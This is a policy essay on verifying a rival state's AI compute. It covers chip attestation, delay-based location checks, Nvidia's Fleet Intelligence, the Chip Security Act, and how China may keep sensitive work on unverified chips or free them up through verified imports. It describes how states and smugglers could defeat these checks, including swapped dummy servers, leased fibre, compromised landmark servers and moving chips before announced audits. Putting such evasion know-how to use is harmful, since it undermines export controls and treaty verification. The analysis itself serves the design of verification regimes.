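# Verified Imports, Unverified Chips: How Much of a Rival's AI Compute Must Be Covered by Verification

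## Verified chips, unverified chips and the partial-coverage problem

The partial-coverage problem arises when outsiders want to know what a state does with artificial intelligence but can check only some of its computers. Suppose a state declares 100,000 imported AI chips at one data centre, and checks confirm that each chip is genuine and roughly where its owner said it was. The state also has another data centre a few hundred kilometres away, full of chips that it made at home or bought from smugglers, and outsiders never check those. The declaration is correct but incomplete, and further checks at the declared site would never reveal the omission.

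A seller who worried that the buyer had resold the chips now knows whether that happened. But a government that worried about sensitive work, meaning military and intelligence uses of AI or the training of powerful models beyond some agreed limit, has learned very little, because the state could do all of it at the undeclared site.

Here, a chip is *verified* if an outside party can check its location, identity or use, through features built into the chip or monitoring around it, and *unverified* otherwise. *Coverage* is the share of a state's total AI computing power that comes from verified chips, and the *unverified remainder* is the absolute amount that comes from unverified chips. If V is the verified amount and U is the remainder, coverage is V / (V + U).

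Coverage can rise while the unverified remainder stays the same. If the undeclared site holds 25,000 chips of the same kind, coverage is 100,000 out of 125,000, or 80%. If the state then imports another 400,000 verified chips, coverage rises above 95%, but the remainder is still 25,000, and any project that fitted on those chips still fits. Coverage is also hard to measure in practice, because verification supplies V but not U, which has to be estimated by other means.

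### What the chips do, and how to count them

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters. To train one, engineers run examples through it, use chips to compute how far each output is from the right one, and adjust every parameter slightly to shrink the error, repeating the process an enormous number of times. No single chip could finish the arithmetic for a large model in a reasonable time, so thousands of chips split the work and exchange partial results over fast links. Running a finished model, called inference, uses the same kind of multiplication with the parameters held fixed to produce an answer piece by piece. The same chip can do both jobs, whether for an army sorting satellite photographs or a bank answering customers.

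Outsiders try to verify computing power, or compute, because the other ingredients of AI are hard to track. Code and data can be copied across borders in seconds, whereas chips are physical objects that have serial numbers and use a lot of electricity. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), points out that a handful of companies design and make the most advanced chips. Those companies know how many they sold and who the first buyer was.

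Because chips differ in performance, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), based on the H100, a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Each chip counts as its performance divided by the H100's, so 100,000 chips with two-fifths of the H100's speed come to 40,000 H100e. The result depends somewhat on which measure of performance is used. Nvidia's later H200 has the same peak rate of arithmetic as the H100 but more and faster memory, so it counts as one H100e by peak arithmetic and more than one on tasks limited by memory. Totals from different analysts can differ for this reason alone.

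### How a chip proves what it is

Smugglers can exploit inspections that count chips by reading labels. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. According to the charges, the men had already shipped the real servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas carrying the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed at the inspection as an assistant from a local law firm.

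Attestation identifies a chip by a cryptographic key rather than a sticker. During manufacture, the maker gives each chip a private key, a secret number that is supposed never to leave it. The maker also certifies a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures without learning the secret. The verifier sends the chip a new random number. The chip uses its private key to sign that number along with measurements of the firmware (low-level software) it is running, then sends back the result. The verifier checks the signature with the public key. Replaying an old reply fails because the random number is new, and a dummy server fails because it has no private key.

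In Nvidia's version, the signed measurements go to a company service that compares them with reference values for each firmware build and returns a pass or a fail. According to Nvidia, a pass establishes that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware. The check depends on the key staying secret, because anyone who extracted it could make another machine impersonate the chip.

### How a chip shows roughly where it is

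Satellite positioning would be the obvious way to find a chip, but the signals struggle to get inside data centres, and IAPS cites a demonstration in which researchers faked them with about $200 of equipment. The better candidate uses delay. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if T is the one-way time in milliseconds, the chip can be at most

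D = 200 × T

kilometres away. A reply that arrives six milliseconds after the challenge went out took about three each way, which puts the chip within 600 kilometres. Several landmarks give several circles, and the chip must lie where they overlap. The signature matters here as well, since without it any computer near the landmark could reply on the chip's behalf.

This evidence can show that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far away. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that whoever hosts the chip can add delay but cannot make a signal travel faster than physics allows. A quick reply to a nearby landmark can therefore confirm that a chip is in Malaysia, but a chip that replies slowly or not at all might be anywhere.

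The method is also imprecise. The same paper located one chip to within 79 kilometres where landmarks were dense and another to within 298 kilometres where the nearest honest landmark was farther away. IAPS gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 kilometres for delay methods generally, and Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a best case of about 20 miles from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. The error arises partly because internet traffic takes indirect routes. IAPS traced a packet that travelled 11,050 kilometres from Moscow to New York, which are about 7,500 kilometres apart. Delay methods are still precise enough to tell most countries apart, but not to distinguish a chip in Gdańsk from one in Kaliningrad, a Russian city about 100 kilometres away.

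A chip whose owner leases private fibre replies faster than expected, so methods that allow for ordinary congestion will misjudge its location. A verifier can close that gap by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which nobody can beat. The circles then grow by half, and IAPS found in a modest trial with real delay data that honest chips might fail the test more than half the time. An adversary could also take over a landmark. IAPS concludes that delay checks would deter most smugglers, but that opponents who have large resources and do not mind being caught call for a much higher standard, provably secure hardware or software. It includes the harder cases of treaty verification in that class, so delay checks that suffice against a reseller in Singapore may well not suffice against a government.

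### What a passed check leaves open

Attestation and location checks don't show what a chip is being used for. In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. An Nvidia chip there could pass attestation every day and respond to a landmark server in Singapore within a millisecond or two, all while training a model for a customer in Beijing.

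Avellar and Grunewald distinguish between checks on where a chip is, who uses it and what it computes. They rate delay-based location as highly effective. For use, they give a low rating to comparing a customer's declared purpose with its known line of business, and a medium rating to auditing how much capacity cloud companies supply to whom. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes stronger checks. It would have inspectors rerun declared jobs to see whether the results match, and would limit the speed of the links between chips so that inference could continue but large-scale training could not. If these methods gave too little assurance, the chips would have to be switched off. Any claim that chips are verified should therefore include what was verified, since a state with high coverage for location may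 have almost none for use.

### Where the features stand in late 2026

The most advanced commercial tool is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia announced in December 2025 as optional software that customers install themselves to monitor their chips. Nvidia said its chips contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. China's cybersecurity regulator had questioned the company about such features, TRT World reported. An Nvidia official said at the time of the announcement that the software would estimate location from the delay in communicating with servers that Nvidia runs. When Nvidia released the service to all customers in 2026, its technical post explained the attestation step in detail but did not describe a method for estimating location, so public information about that method comes mainly from press accounts.

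On 30 November 2026, with its chief executive Jensen Huang about to face Congress over chips that had reached China, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for overseas "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia will use it to confirm for Commerce Department audits which chips they hold and where. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for customers who refuse.

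Fleet Intelligence cannot attest the H200, the Nvidia chip that Washington has licensed for Chinese buyers. The tool covers only Nvidia's two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and the H200 belongs to the previous one, Hopper. The Korea Times puts the approvals at about 880,000 chips, a figure that includes AMD's comparable MI325X and counts permissions rather than deliveries. The obstacle to covering Hopper chips does not look fundamental, since Avellar and Grunewald report a working, if rudimentary, delay check on the H100, which is also a Hopper chip.

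Legislation may extend verification to more chips. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, aims to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. It would make the Secretary of Commerce require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced AI chips. The original bill gave the authorities 180 days to act, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, while the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026 allows a year. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that a delay check is only one of about four ways to comply. The Commerce Department would choose the method, and it could choose periodic on-site audits. Nothing in the text requires these audits to be unannounced, so an owner who knows the date could move chips beforehand.

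The chip industry fought the bill, and the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's staff had told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that of course they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not confirm this. Foster's account is easy to believe because the estimated costs are low. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware at under $1 million and the landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

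By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland, citing people familiar with the talks, reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to put it into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The negotiators had not yet released the final text. The same package would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Together, the measures would put tracking on chips sent elsewhere and keep the chips best able to attest out of China. That is sensible if the aim is to stop smuggling, but it does little to show what China itself is running.

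All of these instruments depend on a seller who cooperates. Nvidia can put a condition on a neocloud's next order, and Congress can put one on Nvidia, but neither can make Huawei build in a key that foreigners may test. The owner of a smuggled chip need not install the software or connect the machine to a landmark. A registry would show that the chip had stopped reporting, but not where it went. Finding undeclared computers takes other methods, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several, including inspections, suppliers' records and satellite images.

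Nuclear inspectors learned this from failing to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Avellar and Grunewald write that the International Atomic Energy Agency's early safeguards relied heavily on routine inspection of particular facilities, and that this contributed to the failure. The agency afterwards began to assess each state as a whole.

Nvidia has said, according to Infobae, that the diversion of American chips is a drop in the ocean compared with the capacity China already has. The company meant this as a defence of its exports. If it is right, there is also reason to doubt how much tracking those exports can reveal, because most of China's capacity would go unmeasured. How much of a state's compute must verification cover, and for which claims about that state?

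## Why a buyer would separate sensitive work, and whether buyers do

Checks on some of a state's chips reveal something about its sensitive work only if part of that work runs on those chips. Suppose a state splits a secret project into n computing jobs, each with a chance s of landing on a verified chip, and suppose inspectors would recognise any job that did. The chance that they see at least one is

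1 − (1 − s)^n

If the state assigns jobs to chips at random, s equals coverage, and even 20% coverage exposes a project of ten jobs about 89% of the time. If the state keeps all ten jobs on unverified chips, s is zero, and inspectors see none of them even at 95% coverage.

*Segregation* means deliberately running sensitive work on unverified chips and other work on verified ones. It has to be strict to succeed. If on average one sensitive job in a hundred runs on a verified chip by mistake, a project of a hundred such jobs still has a 63% chance of exposure. So it matters how carefully real buyers sort their work, and the evidence on that is patchy.

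### Smuggling, tampering and renting abroad

Smuggling is about how a chip arrives, not how it is used. A smuggler may sell to a hospital, and a state that makes enough of its own chips can separate its sensitive work without any smuggled ones.

Tampering means defeating a chip's features, for instance by extracting its private key. A state that keeps its sensitive work on unverified chips has no need to do this. Its verified chips run the commercial work their owners declared, and every reply they send is accurate, so making them harder to tamper with would not help an outsider.

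Renting abroad moves the work onto somebody else's chips in another country. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, wrote in its 2026 annual report that Chinese companies had used Nvidia chips remotely in third countries such as Malaysia, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*. The Commerce Department issued a rule the same week to block such remote use. Location checks would miss it, as they would in Johor, but a cloud company's customer records can expose it. Segregated work at home leaves no such record with a foreign company. A state can also combine these practices by smuggling chips in and then reserving them for its army.

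### Why a buyer would bother

A buyer may fear that the seller can watch the chips or switch them off. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, then the best chip Nvidia could legally sell to China. A backdoor is a hidden way into a machine. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator feared someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, and that Nvidia said its chips have no backdoors. The official news agency's account, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (China Daily, 2025), described the risks as alleged.

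The regulator gave two reasons, according to TRT World. American lawmakers had called for tracking features on exported chips, and American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. The proposal to verify chips had become part of the case against buying them. Even features that only report a rough location give the buyer a reason to move sensitive work elsewhere.

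A military unit can prevent surveillance and block remote shutdown commands by disconnecting its machines from the internet. Disconnecting would not help with a chip designed to stop working unless it received regular permits from its maker. A buyer who cannot inspect the whole design has to rely on Nvidia's assurance that its chips contain no such mechanism.

Ordinary military secrecy also puts sensitive work on unverified chips, even when the buyer trusts the seller. Armed forces keep classified networks physically apart from the internet and let few people near them. A chip on such a network cannot answer a landmark's challenge, so even a chip built with every verification feature becomes unverified once it is installed there. The United States isolates its classified networks too, so an outsider can't take unreachable chips as a sign of bad faith.

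A buyer may also separate sensitive work to evade a limit. No treaty yet caps the training of frontier models, so for that kind of limit the motive is still a prediction. But US export rules already impose a smaller limit. Since January 2026, the rules for H200 exports have required safeguards that keep blacklisted organisations and military users from reaching the chips remotely, according to The Straits Times' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. A Chinese cloud company that obeys must turn away its military customers, who will then look for other chips that the seller can't see.

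These motives would lead buyers to choose different chips. A buyer who fears the seller should avoid all American chips, including smuggled ones, because smuggling would not remove a backdoor. One who only wants secrecy could use a smuggled Nvidia chip on a closed network. One who is evading a limit would take any chip that outsiders cannot check and avoid a verified one, whoever made it. So if China's military buys smuggled Nvidia chips, that is evidence against a strong fear of the seller, but very little evidence of how the same military would treat verified chips.

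### What Beijing has told buyers to do

By 12 August 2025, less than two weeks after the summons, the Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of firms discouraging use of the H20. *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), citing unnamed people, reports that the guidance most strongly discouraged state enterprises and private companies from using the chips for government or national-security work. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the government also barred state-funded data centres from using foreign AI chips.

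Beijing took a similar line on the more powerful H200. The Decoder (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reported in January that Beijing would let companies buy H200s for commercial use but keep the ban on purchases by the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises. This is the clearest sign of an official policy of separation, although it rests on press reports rather than a published rule.

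Six months later Beijing set conditions for the private companies it was willing to let buy H200s. *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they had to state how many chips they needed and why, and that the total might be below 200,000. According to Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026), the companies could use the chips only to train models on public data, which excluded data such as customer records, and had to use Chinese processors for inference. In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. Goel's *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* reports that Beijing wants companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland.

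Beijing therefore sorts work by user and by how secret the data are. This only partly matches the sorting that would worry an inspector, because Beijing's rules keep the military off American chips but steer frontier training towards them. Goel, citing the Financial Times, writes that most Chinese developers still rely on Nvidia for training.

Chinese developers train on imported Nvidia chips because the alternatives are poor and scarce. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek tried several times to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed, and went back to Nvidia chips for training while keeping Ascend for inference. In a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed, its founder tells investors that he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips for a frontier model and received 16,000. If an agreement limited frontier training and China wanted to exceed the limit in secret, it would have to move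 that training onto smuggled chips or onto domestic chips that its developers have struggled to use.

It's also unclear how much of the policy comes from security fears. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in May 2026 that Beijing was holding back purchases to keep investment focused on its domestic industry, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. Beijing had also considered requiring anyone who bought Nvidia chips to buy domestic ones as well, which would protect Huawei's sales but not improve security. Still, a government that cared only about sales would have little reason to forbid customer data on imported chips. The ban on state users fits both explanations, since Beijing can command those buyers most easily.

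### Huang's claim and the military's shopping lists

On 13 July 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on CNN that the US government did not need to worry about China's military using his company's chips. "They simply can't rely on it," he said, because access could be "limited at any time" (South China Morning Post, *Nvidia CEO Huang says China's military unlikely to use US AI chips*). Huang was in effect saying that the military would choose to keep its work off US chips. He had an obvious commercial interest in the claim. If he was right, exported chips do little for China's military directly, but checks on those chips also reveal nothing about its computing.

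His reason is stronger for an army that builds a particular chip into thousands of missiles or command posts than for a laboratory that needs a dozen chips for one research project. The army will need replacements for decades, and a foreign government can cut those off, while the laboratory owns its chips once they arrive. Nvidia has since made a different argument. According to The Wire China, a company spokesperson said that China has "millions of domestic chips, more than enough for every military use". If that is true, the military could do without American chips, but it may still choose to use them.

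Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have the best public evidence on that choice. It comes from requests for proposals, in which units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) describe what they want to buy and invite suppliers to bid. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of requests published in 2023 and 2024. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), McFaul and Bresnick used a larger collection, covering three years, to ask whether American computing power helps the PLA. They quoted Huang's claim and found evidence for and against it.

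Many of the requests require domestic technology, which is consistent with Huang's account. But McFaul and Bresnick also count hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s, which the United States bars from export to China, to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with the help of two Chinese language models. In July 2025 another request was for a server with H20s for a simulated "demonstration and verification system". A year earlier a unit had asked for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer and required a supplier that could provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. Most requests were for hardware to run on the unit's own premises, as one would expect of an organisation that values secrecy.

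Huang's "simply can't" is too strong, because some PLA units wanted American chips enough to ask for them by name in public. The PLA may still prefer domestic chips where they are good enough. McFaul and Bresnick say they can't assess from the documents how widely the PLA uses American chips. Requested chips may not have been delivered, and the most secret purchases presumably never appear in public notices. McFaul and Bresnick also don't give the share of requests that demand domestic technology, so "many" can't be compared with "hundreds". The quantities in their examples are also small. Sixteen H100s can comfortably run or adapt an existing model, but ByteDance's August delivery alone had more than 600 times as many chips.

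All three hardware examples date from before Beijing's guidance of August 2025, so they cannot show whether units obeyed it. Later evidence suggests the separation remained incomplete. According to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), the US-China commission reported in November 2026 that China was trying to evade export controls to obtain advanced chips for its military AI programme, and that domestic chips such as Huawei's Ascend still trailed Nvidia's. That performance gap gives any unit ordered to buy Chinese chips a continuing reason to want Nvidia's instead.

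A "domestic" label isn't reliable evidence of separation either. For WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese firms, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*. He traced a purchasing network of 374 companies and found that American accelerators (AI chips) often appeared in the records disguised inside "domestic" Chinese servers. A seller might do this to hide the chips from American investigators, or to satisfy a buyer's rule that equipment must be Chinese. Either way, a researcher who counts domestic servers in tenders will overestimate separation.

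### Purchases by universities and institutes

Much of the evidence after August 2025 concerns universities and research institutes that work with the defence industry. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, reviewed Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026. It found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips worth $1.7 million. They bought the chips as part of contracts worth millions of dollars, through suppliers without Nvidia credentials. Most of the institutions had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. C4ADS considers its figures almost certainly too low because it counted only chips that the documents named.

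A buyer's ties to the defence industry are weaker evidence of sensitive work than they seem. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), an earlier fact sheet from the same investigation, lists several of the buyers and the purposes they declared. A state telecommunications institute bought four A100s for a communications management platform. Shanghai Maritime University invited bids for two A800s and ten gaming cards to operate a container terminal remotely. C4ADS flags this case because the university has supplied a ship-design institute that belongs to a state defence manufacturer. The declared purposes may be genuine or they may be cover, and the records can't show which. They show that restricted chips reach institutions close to the military, but not that sensitive work runs on them.

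Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which conducts research related to military aircraft, missiles and satellites, is a more serious case. The United States blacklisted it in 2001. Reuters found, as The Straits Times reported, that its management school bought two H200s in October 2026. Those chips are unlikely to be for missile research, but in January the university's cybersecurity school had awarded two seven-month contracts for access to servers with eight H200s each, to fine-tune AI models and train them by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results). Another contract, in April, called for at least 24 A100s for structural and fluid-dynamics simulations. Reuters reviewed 26 records from 2026, and several of the institutions in them had close links to the defence industry or military research.

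The January contracts came months before the first sizeable licensed shipments of H200s reached the mainland in August, so the chips in those contracts probably came by another route. The defence university was also renting from Chinese companies, so its work ran on commercial suppliers' machines, which strict segregation would rule out. If those suppliers' chips had been subject to checks on use, inspectors might have caught the university's work.

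Universities may learn to hide such purchases. According to CNA's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs*, the October notice and another from September had become inaccessible by 12 November, the day after Reuters published its report. Public procurement records are probably most informative when the people writing them don't expect foreign readers, and each exposé makes such readers more likely.

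Evidence of military work on domestic chips is thinner, partly because nobody outside China has a reason to trace chips that break no export rule. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) describes the Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center, which opened in 2022 as a general-purpose AI centre on domestic processors and also advertises "smart military" services such as drone development and the analysis of combat data. Segregation only requires the state to keep sensitive work off verified chips, and the centre has none, so civilian and military customers can share the building without exposing anything to outsiders. The centre's caution about foreign technology did not extend to its software, which in 2023 included 49 foreign applications and 11 Chinese ones.

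Strider, an intelligence company, and SCSP, a non-profit focused on American competitiveness, also screened the owners, operators and suppliers of China's AI data centres, together with their parent companies. Of 856 organisations, 88 (about one in ten) had a relationship with the military, the defence industry or an organisation under US restrictions, though that relationship could be as slight as a supply contract. The figure is a reason to doubt that China has separate civilian and military data centres, but it does not show what runs on which chip.

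### Models cross the boundary between chips

Even if a state kept all its sensitive work off verified chips, that work could still use models trained on them. A finished model is a file of parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters, the size that the PLA laboratory named in its request for H100s, takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and fits on a cheap portable drive. A commercial company can train such a model on verified chips, declare the job truthfully and publish the file. A military contractor can then copy it onto a closed network, adjust it with classified data and run it on domestic chips. Inspectors at the company's data centre would find nothing wrong, because no sensitive work took place there.

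The PLA already uses commercial models for military work. McFaul and Bresnick reviewed military requests for systems based on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others, and note that DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber-warfare training system that could work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Other units asked for DeepSeek models to help command groups of unmanned vehicles, compare images, analyse flight paths, and support propaganda and "psychological attack". As one example of military adoption, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that PLA Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese firm on a DeepSeek-powered system (CNAS 2026).

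McFaul and Bresnick conclude from this that limiting China's commercial labs also limits its military because, as far as they know, those labs, not the government, build the country's best models. The argument is sound for models that the labs could not have trained otherwise, but weaker where the military can get a comparable model from abroad. Strider and SCSP describe a Chinese military platform called Tianji that uses a leading American language model as one of its foundations. That model was trained on chips outside China's stock, so verifying every chip in China would have missed the training.

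Hardware still sets some limits once the PLA has the model. The PLA needs chips to run it, and more chips to run more copies or get faster answers. To train on classified data, it needs chips it trusts with that data. Separation therefore affects how much the PLA can do with a model and how far it can specialise one, more than how capable the original model is.

A company could also train a model on unverified chips and then serve it to paying customers on verified ones, and the finished file would not show where the training happened. Developers could disclose this voluntarily, but when Hugging Face, the main host for openly published models, examined the 4,000 most-downloaded ones, it found little information on training hardware. An inspector therefore could not trace a country's published models back to the chips that produced them.

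### How much of this is observation

The evidence for segregation as defined here is almost entirely indirect, because buyers in China have had very few verified chips to avoid. The Nvidia chips in the procurement records are mostly restricted models bought through resellers, and nobody has reported that outsiders were checking any of them. A PLA unit that runs a smuggled H100 is using an American chip, contrary to Huang's claim, but an unverified one. The purchases described by CSET, WireScreen and C4ADS show that Chinese buyers do not sort sensitive work strictly by the nationality of the chip, but they cannot show whether the same buyers would keep that work off chips that outsiders can check.

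Beijing's preference for separation is better documented. According to several press reports, it told state and national-security users to avoid American chips, and PLA tenders often demand domestic technology. Compliance in the rest of the system is doubtful. Universities with defence ties went on buying and renting Nvidia chips in 2026, and some announced it on their own websites. If those buyers were equally careless with verified chips, they would run some sensitive jobs on them, and inspectors would have a fair chance of noticing. But the careless cases are also the ones outsiders can see, so the whole system probably looks less disciplined than it is.

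A government designing verification should nevertheless assume that classified military work will stay on unverified chips. Secrecy alone would be reason enough to keep it there, and the amounts in the published requests are small enough that doing so would require little sacrifice. The assumption is less certain for frontier training, because Chinese labs still want American chips for it and Beijing currently lets them use some. Whether that would last under a treaty limit depends on how many unverified chips China could spare, and verified imports may increase that number by taking over commercial work.

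## How verified imports can free unverified chips

A state that buys verified chips for its banks and internet companies may no longer need all the unverified chips that used to serve them. It can then give the spare ones to its army or to a secret training project without cheating on the imports. This release of unverified chips for sensitive work is called *displacement*.

The argument has three premises. First, imported chips must be able to do at least some of the work that unverified chips did before. Second, companies must move existing work to the imports instead of just taking on more work. Third, the freed chips must suit the sensitive work, and the state must be able to get hold of them.

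### An invented example

Suppose a state uses 700,000 unverified chips for commercial work and 300,000 for sensitive work. It then imports 500,000 verified chips, and all the chips perform equally. If its companies need no more computing power than before, they can move 500,000 chips' worth of work to the imports, which frees 500,000 unverified chips. The state can then increase the number of chips doing sensitive work from 300,000 to 800,000. Verification now covers a third of the state's chips, up from zero, and the imports pass every check.

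If the companies have another 500,000 chips' worth of work waiting, they put all the imports on that work and keep their old chips busy. No unverified chips become free, so sensitive work stays at 300,000 chips.

Real buyers would probably fall somewhere in between. The displacement rate, d, is the share of imported computing power that replaces unverified chips instead of adding to commercial work. If V is the amount of verified imports and S is the unverified computing power already in sensitive use, sensitive work can grow to

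S + d × V

Companies cannot release more chips than they have, so the rule holds only until d × V reaches the unverified computing power in commercial use, which is 700,000 chips here. At three different rates, the same state would look like this:

| Displacement rate | Unverified chips released | Most chips available for sensitive work | Chips doing commercial work | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
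| 0 | 0 | 300,000 | 1,200,000 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 200,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 33% |
| 1 | 500,000 | 800,000 | 700,000 | 33% |

Coverage is the same in every row, although the most that sensitive work can use differs by 500,000 chips.

Even without imports, the state could put all 1,000,000 unverified chips on sensitive work by leaving its companies with none. Imports do not raise that ceiling, but they make it easier to approach. An analyst estimating the most a rival could do can therefore look at the unverified remainder and ignore d. A seller deciding whether to export needs d, because it measures what the sale changes.

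Inspecting the imports won't reveal d. A verified chip that runs a bank's chatbot looks the same whether the chatbot is new or ran on domestic chips last month. An outsider would have to find out what the bank did with its old chips, which outsiders cannot check.

A state can also displace chips without taking any away from a company. Domestic factories make new chips every year, and companies that can fill their data centres with imports stop competing for the domestic ones. The army then gets a larger share of them.

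### Whether Chinese and imported chips are interchangeable

Nvidia's tool cannot attest H200s, so for now any sold to China add directly to the unverified remainder. This is a simpler problem than displacement, and the displacement argument applies to H200s only if outsiders find a way to check them.

*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, compares the H200 with Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend series. The H200 has more mature software, better networking across large clusters, and more performance per watt, but the gap narrows when engineers tune a whole Chinese system of hardware and software together. Memory also matters, because a model's parameters have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. If each chip has less memory, the model must be split among more chips, which then spend more time exchanging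 results.

These differences make it easy to move commercial work onto an H200, but harder to move sensitive work onto the Chinese chip it replaces. Running a finished model to sort satellite photographs needs fewer chips working together than training does, so weak networking should slow it less. Freed Ascend chips would therefore help an army run models more than they would help a secret laboratory train a new one. DeepSeek's difficulties with Ascend chips suggest the same.

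That limit disappears if the freed chips are older Nvidia ones, which China either imported before anyone proposed verification features or got through smugglers. Beijing's rules make this more likely because they let companies use H200s only for training. Most companies already train on Nvidia chips, so new H200s would tend to replace older Nvidia chips, which are the best unverified chips for frontier training. The companies might well keep using the older chips for other work, though.

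If Chinese chips achieve a smaller share of their rated speed than H200s do, one H100e of imports can free more than one H100e of domestic chips. The displacement rate stays between 0 and 1 only if V measures the work the chips actually do.

### Whether companies would release any chips

Chinese companies want many more Nvidia chips than they can get. According to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. IFP estimates that the American rule could permit exports of up to one million, about half the number ordered. That many H200s would have about four times the computing power that China could manufacture that year. The total that Beijing later considered was less than a tenth of what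 buyers had ordered.

With that much work waiting, the first imports would mostly add to commercial computing, and d would be close to zero. But orders are imperfect evidence of demand. Buyers who expect rationing often order more than they need, and a company may want H200s so it can retire its Ascend chips. IFP's figure also dates from January, before Beijing set conditions on purchases.

Some imports would replace rented computing power instead of replacing domestic chips or taking on waiting work. Tang and Tran expect that companies able to buy H200s might rent less from American cloud providers, because owning chips can be cheaper and less exposed to policy changes. This would free no unverified chips in China, but it would move work away from providers whose customer records an investigator might examine.

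Unmet demand prevents displacement only if companies decide where chips go. The government can send domestic chips to the army even when companies are waiting for them, but it is restrained by the harm this would do to those companies. Each imported chip reduces that harm. A government that had kept 100,000 chips from the army to supply its internet companies might send them to the army once H200s arrived, even if many commercial orders were still unfilled. So d depends partly on a political decision and cannot be determined from demand figures alone.

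Beijing's rules on who buys which chips also affect d, but not all in the same direction. State buyers are already supposed to use domestic chips, so imports go to private companies. Those companies also compete with the state for domestic chips, and DeepSeek apparently got far fewer of these than it wanted. If private companies could import enough H200s, they might stop waiting for Huawei's chips, and the state could buy those chips instead.

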